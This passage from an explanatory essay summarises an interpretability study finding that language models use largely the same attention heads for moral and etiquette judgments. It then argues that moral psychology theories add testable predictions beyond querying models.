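All these tests rely on a model's answers. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked inside 14 open models to find out whether they process moral judgments separately from other judgments. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or so. Some pairs were about morality, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Others were about manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked which standard each pair involved, and 227 pairs passed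 this check.

The researchers studied *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on the worse phrase but replaced one head's output with that head's output from the run on the better phrase. If the model's verdict became more favourable, that head helped to produce it. In each model, they picked the ten heads with the largest effects on an earlier set of moral phrases, relative to neutral ones.

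These heads mattered about as much for the other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, averaged 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. This result is more convincing because the heads were chosen using moral phrases, which should have pushed the ratio above 1. The heads also mattered outside the researchers' own phrases. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS tests, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

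The models still carried information about which standard applied. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the same standard as the human raters for 81% to 92% of the prompts. Removing the information linked to moral words from eight of the models usually weakened their moral verdicts, but only by 2% to 11%.

These models seem to use largely the same components to judge a cruel act and a rude one, though they also distinguish the moral matter from the non-moral one. A developer who altered those components to correct a model's moral judgments would probably change its judgments of manners too. The study doesn't show whether people's minds work this way, and it didn't compare moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, with each other. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so bigger ones may be organised differently.

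### What a theory still adds

A developer who needs the average American's view of a familiar act can get a good estimate from a language model without any theory. GPT-4.5 can rate laughing at a job interview, for example, but the reasons it gives when asked may not be what produced the rating. A theory provides an explanation that researchers can test. Cushman's theory, for instance, implies that an accidental burn should raise blame much more than it raises wrongness.

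Theories also predict how judgments should change when the facts change. A model can be accurate on familiar cases and still fail to do this. Centaur, for example, kept giving people's old answers after researchers replaced the instructions. In Levine and colleagues' fishing story, people should approve less of John using his hook once enough others want to use one. A language model might predict this too, but the published study may have been in its training data. A better test would use a new story, with a different number of people and a different threshold.

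Finally, a theory can reveal errors that many models share, which comparing the models with each other would miss. Suppose that several models all rate ignoring a boss's tears as worse than ignoring a sister's. Earp and colleagues' findings about what people expect of relationships imply the opposite. The theory could be wrong rather than the models, but the conflict shows a developer which question to put to people.
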